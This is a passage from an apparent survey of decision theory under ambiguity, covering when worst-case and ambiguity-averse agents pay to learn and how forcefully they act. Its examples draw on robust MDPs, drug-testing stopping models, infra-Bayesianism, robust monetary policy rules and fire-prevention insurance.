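| 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The result depends on whether the set contains the models under which the agent's actions are about equally good. A set made up of a few rival theories often leaves them out. A set that covers a margin of error around an estimate has no gaps, so if the agent is unsure which of two actions is better, the set usually includes a model under which they are equally good.

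The value of the information also depends on whether the agent can randomise. If it could not toss a coin, A and B would each have a worst case of 0, and the agent would give up as much as 5 in payoff for the information even when $t$ could be anything from 0 to 10. Tossing a coin improves the agent's worst case without the information, so the information adds less.

The same reasoning makes it hard for a strict max-min agent to learn how well its controls work. In the earlier example, control may yield anything from 2 to 8, and standardising yields 5.5. If a trial would reveal the true yield of control but reduce the agent's payoff by 1, the worst case is that control proves poor and the agent standardises with 4.5 instead of 5.5. The agent therefore skips the trial.

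Milder aversion can instead raise the value of information. Suppose an agent gives a weight of one-sixth to an option's worst case and five-sixths to its expected value, and can only stay or venture. Learning the venture's payoff in advance is worth up to 1.70 to this agent, compared with 1.04 to the expected-value agent and nothing to the max-min agent. Mild aversion makes venturing without this information much less attractive, but it has less effect on a plan to learn the payoff first and stay if it is bad. The value of information can therefore rise and then fall as aversion grows. Dynamic models of learning under ambiguity examine when agents give up some payoff to get it.

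### Repeated visits and rectangular sets

An agent that faces the same choice many times can learn from the results without a separate probe, but the max-min objective may give it no reason to do so.

In the two-action problem from Grand-Clément's notes, memory raised the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29. The uncertainty set contained only two models, with nothing between them. In one, the first action always led to the good state, and in the other, the second did. Suppose instead that the first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is fixed but may be anything from 0 to 1. If $p$ is one half, the actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn, so the best guarantee over the whole range of $p$ is 2.37, with or without memory.

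Yet learning still helps if $p$ is anything else. The table compares always tossing a coin with the earlier learning policy, which tosses only once:

| True $p$ | Always toss a coin | Toss once, then keep or switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 |

The learning policy is never worse and usually better, but the max-min objective ranks the two as equal because it depends only on the row where they tie. If remembering the first result lowered the learning policy's payoff even slightly, a strict max-min agent would toss a coin forever. A designer could avoid part of this problem by adding a rule for ties, such as choosing the policy with the higher average.

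Grand-Clément proves a general version of this result for sets that are convex and s-rectangular. The "s" stands for "state", because nature chooses separately in each one. For the delivery robot, the odds at one drawbridge would carry no information about the odds at the next. Under these conditions, no policy with memory has a better guarantee than the best policy without it, even if nature fixes all the probabilities once and for all.

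Ho and colleagues explain that many models go further and let nature choose separately for each action. In the two-action problem, both actions might then always lead to the bad state. The guarantee would be zero, and seeing one action fail would give the agent no reason to expect better from the other. Grand-Clément shows that memory does not improve the guarantee for these sets, even when they have gaps.

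As with the drawbridge, memory doesn't help when nature can choose again at every visit. Grand-Clément proves that in this case, as long as nature knows the current state when it chooses, any uncertainty set gives the same guarantee as its rectangular version, and the agent doesn't need memory. The grid operator in Zhao and colleagues' model is in this position because nature picks the worst candidate model again at each step. The operator can't use past failures to rule out any candidate, but it can reduce the flow through a vulnerable line.

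### When uncertainty in different places is linked

Learning can improve the guarantee when the same unknown affects several states. Suppose a robot has two days to get a parcel to an island, and earns 10 if it succeeds. One ferry sails only on days with a westerly wind, and a second sails only on days without one. The robot must book one ferry for both days. The share of westerly days is fixed, but it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

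If the robot tosses a coin to choose a ferry, the worst case is a wind that never changes. One ferry then never sails, and the robot's expected payoff is 5. The robot could instead watch for a day and then book whichever ferry sailed. If the wind never changes, it always books the right ferry and its payoff is 10. Its worst case is now a wind that is westerly half the time, when either ferry has a 75% chance of sailing at least once in two days. The guaranteed expected payoff rises from 5 to 7.5, so a max-min agent would give up as much as 2.5 in payoff for a day of watching.

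The range of possible winds has no gaps, so this is a different exception from the earlier one. Von Neumann's theorem requires the payoff to be linear in the share of westerly days, and with two days to succeed it no longer is. The worst cases for a robot that books without watching first are the extreme winds, which a single day of watching reveals. Watching would have no value if the robot had only one day to deliver the parcel, because the payoff would then be linear, or if nature could change the odds each day.

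*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a six-state problem without rectangularity in which, from one starting state, the only optimal policy depends on what has already happened. But linking the states doesn't always make memory useful. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied a model in which a few shared factors determine the probabilities in every state, as when one underlying trend affects patients at several stages of a disease. If nature can choose each factor independently of the others, an optimal policy still needs no memory. The links make the worst case less extreme, because nature can no longer choose the worst probabilities for each state separately, but they don't make learning useful.

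Another kind of link is a limit on how often things go wrong. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that rectangular models assume every probability takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens. They instead allow at most $D$ departures from the probabilities' usual values. If each of 100 steps has an independent 5% chance of a departure, their formula gives a limit of 13 with 99% confidence, whereas a rectangular model would allow for 100.

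In one version of the model, nature chooses when to depart from the usual probabilities as events unfold, and the agent sees each departure after it happens. A helicopter pilot, for example, knows when there has been a storm. Nature can make only a fixed number of departures, so the best action depends on how many are left. After the last one, the agent can plan with the usual probabilities and no longer needs to prepare for the worst. Past data therefore matter even though nature keeps making new choices.

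Most robust planning nevertheless uses rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues point out that these are essentially the only sets for which the usual step-by-step method of solving an MDP works whatever the rewards are. But if designers choose a convex rectangular set to make the computation manageable, learning can no longer raise the agent's worst-case value, while avoiding or changing a hazard still can. An agent may therefore intervene without investigating first because of the shape of its uncertainty set, and another agent with the same aversion but a different set might investigate first.

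## Theory on information: when ambiguity-averse agents pay to learn

The max-min agents discussed so far chose a whole plan at the start and carried it out. Most real learners reconsider as evidence comes in, so they need a rule for revising a set of beliefs. Ambiguity aversion can then make an agent learn for longer than a Bayesian would, for less time, or not at all, depending on details that look minor, such as whether the agent can safely give up.

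### How a set of beliefs changes with evidence

The usual rule is prior-by-prior updating. The agent starts with a set of probabilities, applies Bayes' rule to each, and judges its options by the worst of the revised probabilities.

Suppose a company is testing a drug. If the drug works, the trial will at some point produce conclusive proof, after ten months on average. If it doesn't work, no proof ever comes. Each month without proof makes it less likely that the drug works, and after $t$ months the odds have fallen to

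$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-t/10}$$

If the company's first estimates range from 80% to 95%, they fall to between 35% and 72% after 20 months without proof, and to between 2.6% and 11.3% after 50. The gap grows from 15 percentage points to 37 before it shrinks to about 9. The highest odds stay 4.75 times the lowest, but the same proportional change in odds moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%. The set of beliefs therefore widens for a time even though the evidence is sound and the company interprets it correctly.

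Some evidence widens the set of probabilities whatever it turns out to be. Take a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin has landed heads. The holder values it at $50 and refuses a dealer's offer of $45. A friend has seen the coin and has also drawn a ball from an urn in which 30% to 70% of the balls are red and the rest are black. The friend offers to say whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads equals the share of red balls. If they don't, it equals the share of black balls. Either share may be as low as 30%, so either answer cuts the ticket's worst-case value to $30, and the holder would then sell for $45. Before the friend speaks, the holder would therefore pay up to $5 to avoid hearing the answer.

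Critics of prior-by-prior updating call this "all news is bad news", an objection that Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) acknowledge in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*. Listening does no harm if the holder can commit in advance to keeping the ticket whatever the friend says, because the ticket still pays out half the time. The earlier result that free information never lowers the guarantee assumed an agent that sticks to its original plan in this way.

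### Testing too long and giving up too early

Auster, Che and Mierendorff asked how long an ambiguity-averse agent collects evidence if it cannot commit to a plan in advance. The agent must choose between two irreversible actions, such as launching a drug or abandoning it, and can keep testing at a constant cost until it chooses. It holds a range of probabilities that the drug works, updates each one separately as evidence arrives, and judges each plan by the probability that is worst for that plan. It also foresees how its own preferences will change and plans accordingly.

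In an invented example of what their equations imply, the right action pays 100, the wrong one pays nothing, and testing costs 1 a month. As before, a working drug takes ten months on average to prove itself. If the drug has probability $p$ of working, a month of testing has a chance of about $p/10$ of proving that it works. Proof is worth 100, because the agent then launches a working drug instead of abandoning it, so the month is worth about $10p$. A Bayesian abandons the drug once $p$ falls to 10%, where the value of another month of testing equals its cost.

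| First estimate that the drug works | When the agent abandons it if no proof comes |
|---|---|
| 50% | Month 22 |
| 40% to 60% | Month 26 |
| 10% to 90% | 44% chance of a random time in the first 23 months, otherwise month 44 |

Modest ambiguity prolongs testing. The Bayesian stops at month 22, when its estimate of the chance that the drug works has fallen to 10%. The ambiguity-averse agent's estimates then range from 7% to 14%. The main risk at this point is abandoning a drug that works, so the agent treats the highest estimate as the worst case and keeps testing until that estimate also falls to 10%.

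At the start, the agent fears the opposite mistake, paying for months of tests on a useless drug. If it could commit to a plan then, it would stop at month 21, which gives an expected payoff of 79 whether or not the drug works. But when month 21 arrives, it no longer wants to stop. With estimates of 40% to 60%, the agent accepts this because the extra five months of testing lower its worst-case value only to 77.7.

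With estimates of 10% to 90%, the agent knows it would go on testing until month 44, which would leave it with only 56 if the drug is useless. Abandoning the drug at once would leave it with nothing if the drug works. It hedges by stopping at random, at a rate of 2% to 3% a month, which makes its expected payoff about 71 whether or not the drug works. After month 23, abandoning a good drug becomes the greater concern, and the agent tests without a break until month 44. An agent that could commit would still guarantee itself 79, so being unable to commit lowers the guarantee by 8.

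Auster and colleagues prove that, when testing is cheap enough, a wider set of beliefs spreads out the stopping times in this way. More ambiguity lengthens the average test if the true chance that the drug works is low, and tends to shorten it if that chance is higher. In the extreme case, where the estimates run from 0 to 100%, failed testing never changes the set, so the agent stops at a constant rate, about 3.2% a month in the example.

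Early stopping depends on foresight. A naive agent, which makes the best plan at each moment without expecting to change its mind, always tests for longer than the corresponding Bayesian. Randomising matters less to early stopping. If the worst case could depend on the result of the agent's coin toss, randomising would no longer help. Yet in a symmetric version of the model with enough ambiguity, the agent would still quit at one point midway, even though it would test just before that point and, if it got past it, just after. Overlong testing and early stopping also occur when the evidence is a gradual, noisy signal instead of a single proof.

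### Learning with consistent plans

Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, see no reason to recommend that an agent make decisions by outmanoeuvring its future self, though this may describe some people well. They study an agent whose plans stay optimal as evidence arrives, which they achieve by enlarging its set of models until the set is rectangular. Nature can then choose one prior for the next signal if the evidence so far favours red, and a different prior if it favours blue.

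The model is applied to Ellsberg's two urns, which hold red and blue balls. Before betting, the agent can pay to see a noisy signal of the share of red balls in the unknown urn. The agent is sure how strongly this urn favours one colour, but not which colour it favours. Its estimates of the chance that the urn favours red range from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ to $(1+\epsilon)/2$, so $\epsilon$ measures the ambiguity.

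More ambiguity leads to more learning up to a cutoff, beyond which the agent learns nothing and bets on the known urn. In a numerical example where the favoured colour makes up 62.5% of the balls, the cutoff is at $\epsilon=0.0488$. An agent whose estimates run from 48% to 52% watches the signal, but one whose estimates run from 47.5% to 52.5% does not. According to the model's formulas, the average watching time rises by less than 1% between no ambiguity and the cutoff, then drops to zero. The drop is sudden because the net benefit of learning shrinks gradually to zero, while the amount of evidence needed to make learning useful does not shrink.

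Two effects discourage the agent from learning. It needs stronger evidence before it prefers a bet on the unknown urn to a bet on the known one. It also expects learning to be slow, because whenever the signals favour red, the worst model of the next signal is the one that leans most towards blue. Convex rectangular sets made learning worthless to a max-min agent in the robust MDPs discussed earlier, but in Epstein and Ji's model they only make it less attractive, because the worst case must come from updated versions of the original priors, which still respond to evidence.

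The agent can also stop early when it has no safe option. Epstein and Ji consider a statistician who must accept one of two hypotheses and loses equally from either error. If every Bayesian with a prior in the statistician's set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the statistician does too. But the statistician may also stop when all of those Bayesians would continue, because each Bayesian is confident of one prior, while the statistician also allows for not knowing how informative the next signals will be. A panel of Bayesian experts can therefore overstate the value of more data to someone who plans for the worst.

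### Ambiguity about each trial

In these models, the agent learns first and acts afterwards. But *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies an agent that receives payoffs while it learns, such as a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and a new one. The standard treatment yields a payoff of $r$. The new one yields either $\underline\theta$ or $\bar\theta$ on average, with $\underline\theta \le r \le \bar\theta$, and random shocks hide which.

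The doctor has a single probability $p$ that the new treatment is the better one, so there is no ambiguity about that. The ambiguity concerns the distribution of the shocks. The doctor has multiplier preferences, so nature may pick any distribution but has less influence the further it strays from the reference model. Its best choice is to shift the shocks downwards, which costs the doctor

$$\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2\alpha}$$

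for as long as the new treatment is in use. Here $\sigma$ is the size of the shocks, $\delta$ is the rate at which the doctor discounts the future, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more ambiguity aversion. The cost is the same whatever the doctor has learned, because evidence about the treatment does nothing to reduce doubts about the shocks.

The doctor uses the new treatment only while $p$ is above the cutoff

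$$\bar p=\frac{(\lambda-1)\,\eta}{\lambda-\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{r-\underline\theta+\sigma^2\delta/2\alpha}{\bar\theta-\underline\theta}$$

The number $\eta$ is the break-even probability for a doctor who cares only about immediate payoffs, and $\lambda>1$ depends on the discount rate and how quickly evidence arrives. Greater ambiguity aversion raises $\eta$, which raises the cutoff, so the doctor explores less.

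Pourbabaee illustrates the model using the example of a standard treatment with a payoff of 0.2 and a new one with a payoff of either 0 or 1. For those figures, the formula puts the cutoff at 4.5% without ambiguity and at 32% with it. The break-even probability for immediate payoffs also rises, from 20% to 71%. The ambiguity-averse doctor therefore needs better odds to keep using the new treatment, but still gives up immediate payoffs to learn about it at probabilities between 32% and 71%.

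In the same illustration, free and unambiguous news from an expert about the new treatment raises the cutoff further, to 64%, because the doctor can now learn about the treatment without using it. The cutoff also rises for a doctor with no ambiguity aversion, from 4.5% to 15%. Greater reluctance to explore is therefore not a reliable sign of ambiguity aversion unless we know what other information the agent has.

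A central bank can be unsure both which hypothesis is true and how the world behaves under each. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) gave a policymaker two models of the American economy, fitted to data up to the early 1960s. The policymaker can exploit a trade-off between inflation and unemployment in only one of them. Learning which model is right would help with later decisions, so the policymaker has a reason to experiment.

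Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008), in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation*, added two fears: that both models are wrong, and that the policymaker's prior probabilities for them are wrong. They computed policies that guard against each and found that the two fears affect the policymaker's decisions differently. Predicting how aversion changes the policy therefore requires knowing what the policymaker distrusts as well as how strong the aversion is overall.

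### Searching when the prize could be anywhere

Whether an ambiguity-averse agent pays to learn also depends on the criterion it uses to judge plans. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) study an agent facing several closed boxes, each of which either holds a prize or is empty. Opening a box costs something, and the agent knows nothing about where the prizes are or how the boxes' contents are related. A max-min agent opens none of them, because in its worst case they are all empty.

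Auster and Che therefore use minmax regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent gets and what it would have got had it known the contents of every box. The agent picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a single box may hold a prize worth 100, and opening it costs 20. An agent that opens it with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $20q$ if the box is empty and $80(1-q)$ if it holds the prize. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so the agent opens the box 80% of the time.

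With more boxes, the agent can also regret having looked in the wrong place. Auster and Che prove that the worst case never needs more than one prize. If the boxes cost almost the same to open, the agent either searches them all in random order until it finds the prize or doesn't start. With the same prize and cost, the chance that it starts is:

| Number of boxes | Chance of starting to search |
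|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 10 or more | 0% |

If one of ten boxes holds the prize, finding it takes 5.5 openings on average, which cost 110, more than the prize is worth. The agent then gives up, even if it is certain that one of the boxes holds the prize, because it has no idea where to begin. A Bayesian could ignore the extra boxes. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations, or clear differences in the cost of opening each box, would encourage the agent to search by giving it a place to start.

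The regret-minimising agent thus searches in cases where a max-min agent would not, but it searches less as the number of boxes grows. This decline comes from the assumption that the prize could be in any box, and it is strongest when nothing distinguishes the boxes.

### Assuming the worst only of what evidence cannot settle

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines weights on hypotheses with worst-case reasoning inside each one. They wanted a theory of learning for agents that are much smaller than the world they live in. Standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely and correctly, and a small agent cannot hold such a hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may be partial. It is a set $\mathcal{U}_i$ of models that agree about some features of the world and leave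 the rest open. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight $w_i$ and, in the simplest version, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_i} R(\pi,P)$$

It averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, and assumes the worst only within each of them.

Suppose the delivery robot has 100 daily trips ahead of it, each taking 30 minutes by the usual route and either 20 or 50 by the canal road, depending on the bridge. The robot considers three hypotheses. Under the first, the bridge is down on every odd-numbered day, and anything may happen on even-numbered days. Under the second, anything may happen on any day. Under the third, a flood makes every trip take 60 minutes by either route. The robot compares keeping to the usual route with a trial, in which it takes the canal road on odd-numbered days until it once finds the bridge up. The table gives the worst-case total in minutes:

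| Hypothesis | Usual route | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge down on odd-numbered days | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Anything may happen | 3,000 | 3,020 |
| Flood | 6,000 | 6,000 |

A max-min robot that puts all these models into a single set faces a worst case of 6,000 minutes under both plans, so it is indifferent between them. Without the flood hypothesis, it keeps to the usual route, because the worst case there is 3,000 minutes, compared with 3,020 under the other plan.

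For the infra-Bayesian robot, the flood adds the same amount to both plans, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, however much weight the robot gives it. The same is true of any hypothesis under which every policy has the same worst case. The robot weighs a possible saving of 500 minutes against a possible loss of 20, and it tries the canal road unless the second hypothesis has more than 25 times the weight of the first. It is therefore willing to risk that loss to learn about the odd-numbered days. It still plans for the worst on even-numbered days, where none of its hypotheses includes a pattern it could learn.

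Infra-Bayesian updating also avoids the trouble with the ticket. For each model, the agent tracks what its plan would have earned if the evidence had come out the other way. Suppose the friend says that the coin and the ball match. If the urn holds only 30% red balls, the ticket now looks poor, but the same urn would have made it look good if they had not matched. These effects cancel out, so the holder keeps the ticket, just as she would have if she had committed to a plan at the start.

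The designer has to choose the hypotheses and their weights, and giving nearly all the weight to "anything may happen" produces a robot that stays put. The example also assumes that a bad trip wastes only 20 minutes. If a single attempt could destroy the robot, the trial might not be worth its worst case, in which the robot also could not use what it learned.

### When aversion raises the demand for information

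A safe way to give up can reverse the effect of ambiguity aversion. Suppose the only change to the drug example is that abandoning the drug pays 50 whether or not it works, perhaps because another company has agreed to buy the laboratory. The Bayesian with an estimate of 50% now gives up after 14 months without proof, and the ambiguity-averse agent with estimates of 40% to 60% gives up after 10. When abandoning the drug was a gamble, this agent tested four months longer than the Bayesian.

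Because the 50 is guaranteed, the agent doesn't have to worry about abandoning a drug that works, so its lowest estimate is always the worst case. Auster and colleagues note that when one state of the world is bad whatever the agent does, an ambiguity-averse agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in its set. In this example, a more pessimistic Bayesian gives up on the drug sooner.

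Ambiguity aversion therefore tends to raise the demand for information when the payoff of every available action depends on an unknown fact that evidence can settle. Wide ambiguity can cancel this increase if the agent foresees that it will test for too long. Aversion lowers the demand when the trials themselves are ambiguous, as with Pourbabaee's doctor. It can also lower the demand when the worst case can change with each new signal, as in Epstein and Ji's model.

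A safe option does not always have this effect. As in the earlier choice between staying and venturing, a mildly averse agent with a safe option may want more information than a neutral one, because the neutral agent would take the gamble without it.

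## Theory on control: when worst-case reasoning calls for stronger action

Besides learning about the odds, an agent can act to change them. Economists in two fields study whether uncertainty makes an agent do this more or less forcefully. Monetary economists study how strongly a central bank should respond when inflation or output strays from its target. Insurance economists study how much people should spend to prevent or limit a loss. In both cases the agent already has the means to intervene, as a central bank does when it sets interest rates. These theories therefore address how strongly an agent uses the control it has, but not whether it would seek control that others hold.

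### Brainard's case for a weaker response

In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how well a policy works should often use less of it. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the argument with a single target. Suppose a central bank expects inflation to be $x$ points too high. If it raises the interest rate by $r$ points, inflation will miss the target by

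$$y=x-(k+\varepsilon)\,r+u$$

Here $k$ is the average effect of a one-point rise, $\varepsilon$ is the bank's error about that effect, and $u$ stands for all other shocks. The two errors are independent and average zero, with variances $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$. If the bank wants to keep the average squared miss small, it minimises

$$E[y^2]=(x-kr)^2+\sigma_k^2r^2+\sigma_u^2$$

The first term is the miss that the bank expects, squared. The second is variability that the bank adds by acting, and it grows with the size of the response. The third doesn't depend on $r$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

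$$r=\frac{x}{k+\sigma_k^2/k}$$

A bank that knew the effect exactly would choose $x/k$, so uncertainty about the effect weakens the response. Uncertainty about the other shocks doesn't change the response, because $\sigma_u^2$ drops out.

If the expected overshoot is 2 points and the effect of a one-point rise averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a rise of 1.6 points. Leaving aside the other shocks, a rise of 2 points would hit the target on average, with an average squared miss of 1. With a rise of 1.6 points, the bank would expect to miss by 0.4, but the average squared miss would fall to 0.8.

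Brainard's argument is about risk, because his bank knows the probabilities. It doesn't show what a bank that knows only which effects are possible should do.

### Worst-case rules that respond more

Early work on worst-case monetary policy seemed to lead to the opposite advice. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, used two equations estimated from American data. In one, inflation depends on past inflation and on the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. In the other, the output gap depends on its own past and on the interest rate after inflation. The central bank sets the interest rate $i$ by a simple rule,

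$$i=g_\pi\,\pi+g_z\,z$$

where $\pi$ is average inflation over the past year and $z$ is the output gap, both measured from their targets. Larger values of $g_\pi$ and $g_z$ mean a more forceful bank.

Onatski and Stock considered models at various distances from the estimated one and looked for the rule that performs best in the worst of them. They did this for several descriptions of what might be wrong:

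| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shocks only | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any mix of bad shocks and model errors, judged by squared misses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Any mix of bad shocks and model errors, judged by the largest miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Errors in every equation that may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Errors only in how inflation, output and interest rates affect each other, which may change over time | 3.0 | 1.73 |

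The last two rules keep the economy stable under the largest model errors that any rule of this form can withstand. All four worst-case rules are more forceful than the first rule, but the gap narrows as the possible errors become more specific. When the errors could not change over time, the rules that withstood the largest errors responded less to inflation than the rule for ordinary shocks and about as much to output.

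Onatski and Stock attribute the forceful rules to a particularly bad case, in which the economy is unstable if left alone and monetary policy has almost no effect on it. Only a strong response then has a chance of stopping runaway inflation, and doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. In Brainard's model, by contrast, doing nothing is safe in the sense that it adds no uncertainty, because the bank misses by a known 2 points on average.

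They also found a case in which worst-case planning gives the bank no reason to act more forcefully. In a simplified version of the model, the bank was unsure only about how strongly output affects inflation. Every rule that was optimal without this uncertainty kept the economy stable for any error smaller than the effect itself, and no rule could keep it stable across a wider range of errors.

Whether the bank should fear a runaway economy depends on which errors it considers plausible. In *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Williams (2003) estimated the errors in the same two equations and concluded that the forceful rules in earlier work probably came from giving too much weight to very slow movements in the economy. A small lasting error about inflation can do great damage over many years, but the equations describe short-run fluctuations and are a poor guide to periods that long.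 When Onatski and Williams considered only errors that play out over 6 to 32 quarters, the length of a typical business cycle, the worst-case rules became less forceful.

The table compares a bank that plans for the worst with one that ignores model errors, so it can't separate the effect of aversion from the effect of uncertainty. Onatski and Williams also computed rules for a bank that averages over possible models. When they treated an unstable economy as unlikely, the averaging bank was slightly more forceful than a bank with no doubts, and the worst-case bank was about as forceful as the bank with no doubts. The averaging and worst-case banks did not face exactly the same set of errors, but the result doesn't support the idea that planning for the worst is what makes policy forceful.

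### What decides the strength of the response

Barlevy uses three small models to show why these results differ. The first is Brainard's, except that the bank knows only the range of possible effects. As before, it expects inflation to be 2 points too high, and its best estimate of the effect is 1. The table compares a bank that minimises its largest possible miss with one that treats every effect in the range as equally likely and minimises the average squared miss. Both ignore the other shocks.

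| Possible effect of a one-point rise | Rise chosen by the averaging bank | Rise chosen by the worst-case bank | Worst-case bank's largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.85 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 2.44 | 2.86 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.57 | 2 | 1.8 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 1.43 | 0 | 2 |

As long as a rate rise is sure to lower inflation, the worst-case bank divides the overshoot by the midpoint of the range of possible effects. Inflation then misses its target by the same amount whether the policy is as weak or as strong as it could be. The response is above 2 if the policy might be much weaker than the best estimate, and below 2 if it might be much stronger.

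The averaging bank always divides by a larger number because it adds Brainard's variance term to the middle of the range. For the same range of effects, uncertainty aversion therefore makes the bank act more forcefully in the first four rows. In the last row, raising the interest rate might push inflation up, so a move in either direction could make matters worse, and the worst-case bank does nothing.

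The last two ranges differ by only 0.2 at each end, yet the worst-case response drops from 2 to 0. Doing nothing reduces the largest possible miss from 2.2 points to 2. But if the true effect is 1, inflation stays 2 points too high when the bank could have hit its target. Barlevy objects that the worst-case rule can give up a great deal in most cases for a small gain in one.

His second model moves the doubt from the policy to the shocks. The bank knows exactly what its policy does, but not how long a disturbance lasts. The disturbance $x_t$ follows

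$$x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\rho$ is its persistence and $\varepsilon_t$ is now a fresh shock. The bank has to act before it sees that shock, so it sets its response to $a\,x_{t-1}$. If it guesses the persistence wrongly, its average squared miss grows by

$$\frac{(\rho-a)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

times the variance of a fresh shock. The denominator shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1, because persistent disturbances build up. It is therefore worse to underreact to a lasting disturbance than to overreact to a brief one.

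If persistence $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, a bank that relies on the midpoint chooses $a=0.7$. Its added loss is 0.21 if $\rho$ is 0.9 but only 0.05 if $\rho$ is 0.5. The worst-case bank raises $a$ to about 0.77, which makes both losses 0.09. A bank that considers every value equally likely chooses 0.74, so uncertainty accounts for about two-thirds of the increase and aversion to it for the rest. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, notes that several economists had already found cases in which uncertainty should make a planner who knows the probabilities respond more strongly.

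The second model assumes that the bank can never change $a$, even after years of data on how long disturbances last. It therefore leaves out the policy experiments discussed in the previous section.

In the third model, the bank has targets for inflation and output but is unsure of the trade-off between them. A shock will push inflation 1 point too high unless the bank reduces output, and the bank gives equal weight to squared deviations from both targets. If one point of lost output removes one point of inflation, the best choice is to leave inflation half a point too high. But if one point of lost output might remove anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the worst case is 0.5. To avoid a deep fall in output, the bank then leaves inflation 0.8 points too high. A bank that averaged over the possible values would leave it 0.57 points too high.

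The worst-case bank protects output more forcefully and fights inflation less, so whether its policy is stronger depends on which target we consider. Worst-case planning shifts the bank's effort towards avoiding the most damaging error. That error may be doing too little, as when disturbances last, or acting at all, as when the policy might have the opposite of its intended effect.

### Limiting a loss or making it less likely

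The theory of prevention separates two kinds of action that central banking models usually combine. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, as sprinklers do in a fire, while self-protection reduces its probability, as safer wiring does. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the distinction in 1972.

In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) used the smooth ambiguity model, which gives extra weight to unfavourable models. They assumed that only the probability of one outcome is ambiguous. For example, the chance of a fire may be unknown, but if there is no fire, the other possibilities have known odds.

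Under this assumption, ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance if the insured outcome is worse than the others taken together. This means that the agent's wealth in that outcome is below its certainty equivalent for the others, which is the sure amount it values as much as the gamble over them. The averse agent acts as if the loss were more likely than its average estimate, so money spent on limiting the loss becomes more valuable. If the insured outcome is better than the others, ambiguity aversion reduces self-insurance.

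The same pessimism can reduce self-protection. The agent pays for prevention whether or not there is a fire, and a dollar matters more to someone who has just had one. An agent that thinks a fire is more likely therefore expects the payment to hurt more. If the payment lowers the probability of a fire by the same number of percentage points under every model, its benefit is the same under all of them, so the pessimistic agent has less reason to make it.

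Alary and colleagues proved that ambiguity aversion then lowers self-protection if the loss is bad enough and the agent minds a gamble of a given size less as it gets richer. A loss is bad enough if an extra dollar would matter more after it than on average in the other outcomes. For a milder loss, ambiguity aversion can raise self-protection. With only two outcomes, such as fire and no fire, any loss is bad enough for a risk-averse agent.

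By contrast, Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, had found that ambiguity aversion raises both kinds of prevention. His setup also had two outcomes and a single period, but he assumed that effort reduces the probability of a loss by the same proportion under every model.

### The assumption on which the results part

In a made-up example, a warehouse owner has \$100,000, and a fire would destroy \$75,000 of it. Utility is the square root of wealth, so an extra dollar adds about twice as much utility after a fire as without one. The chance of a fire is either 10% or 30%. An averaging owner considers the two equally likely and plans for 20%, while a worst-case owner plans for 30%.

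The sprinklers on offer would cut the damage by \$11,000. There are also three ways to make a fire less likely, and each lowers the average chance from 20% to 15%. New wiring removes 5 percentage points whichever figure is right. A patrol removes a quarter of the chance, taking 10% to 7.5% or 30% to 22.5%. A smoking ban works well only where the danger is small, taking 10% to 2% but 30% only to 28%. The table gives the most that each owner would pay:

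| Measure | Averaging owner | Worst-case owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | \$3,480 | \$4,890 |
| New wiring | \$4,260 | \$3,910 |
| Patrol | \$4,260 | \$5,920 |
| Smoking ban | \$4,260 | \$1,550 |

The averaging owner is indifferent between the last three measures, but the worst-case owner would pay almost four times as much for the patrol as for the smoking ban. The wiring fits the assumption of equal reductions, under which Alary and colleagues found that aversion lowers self-protection. The patrol fits Snow's assumption of proportional reductions. The smoking ban makes the chance of a fire more ambiguous because it moves the two figures further apart, and Alary and colleagues proved that aversion lowers self-protection in this case too.

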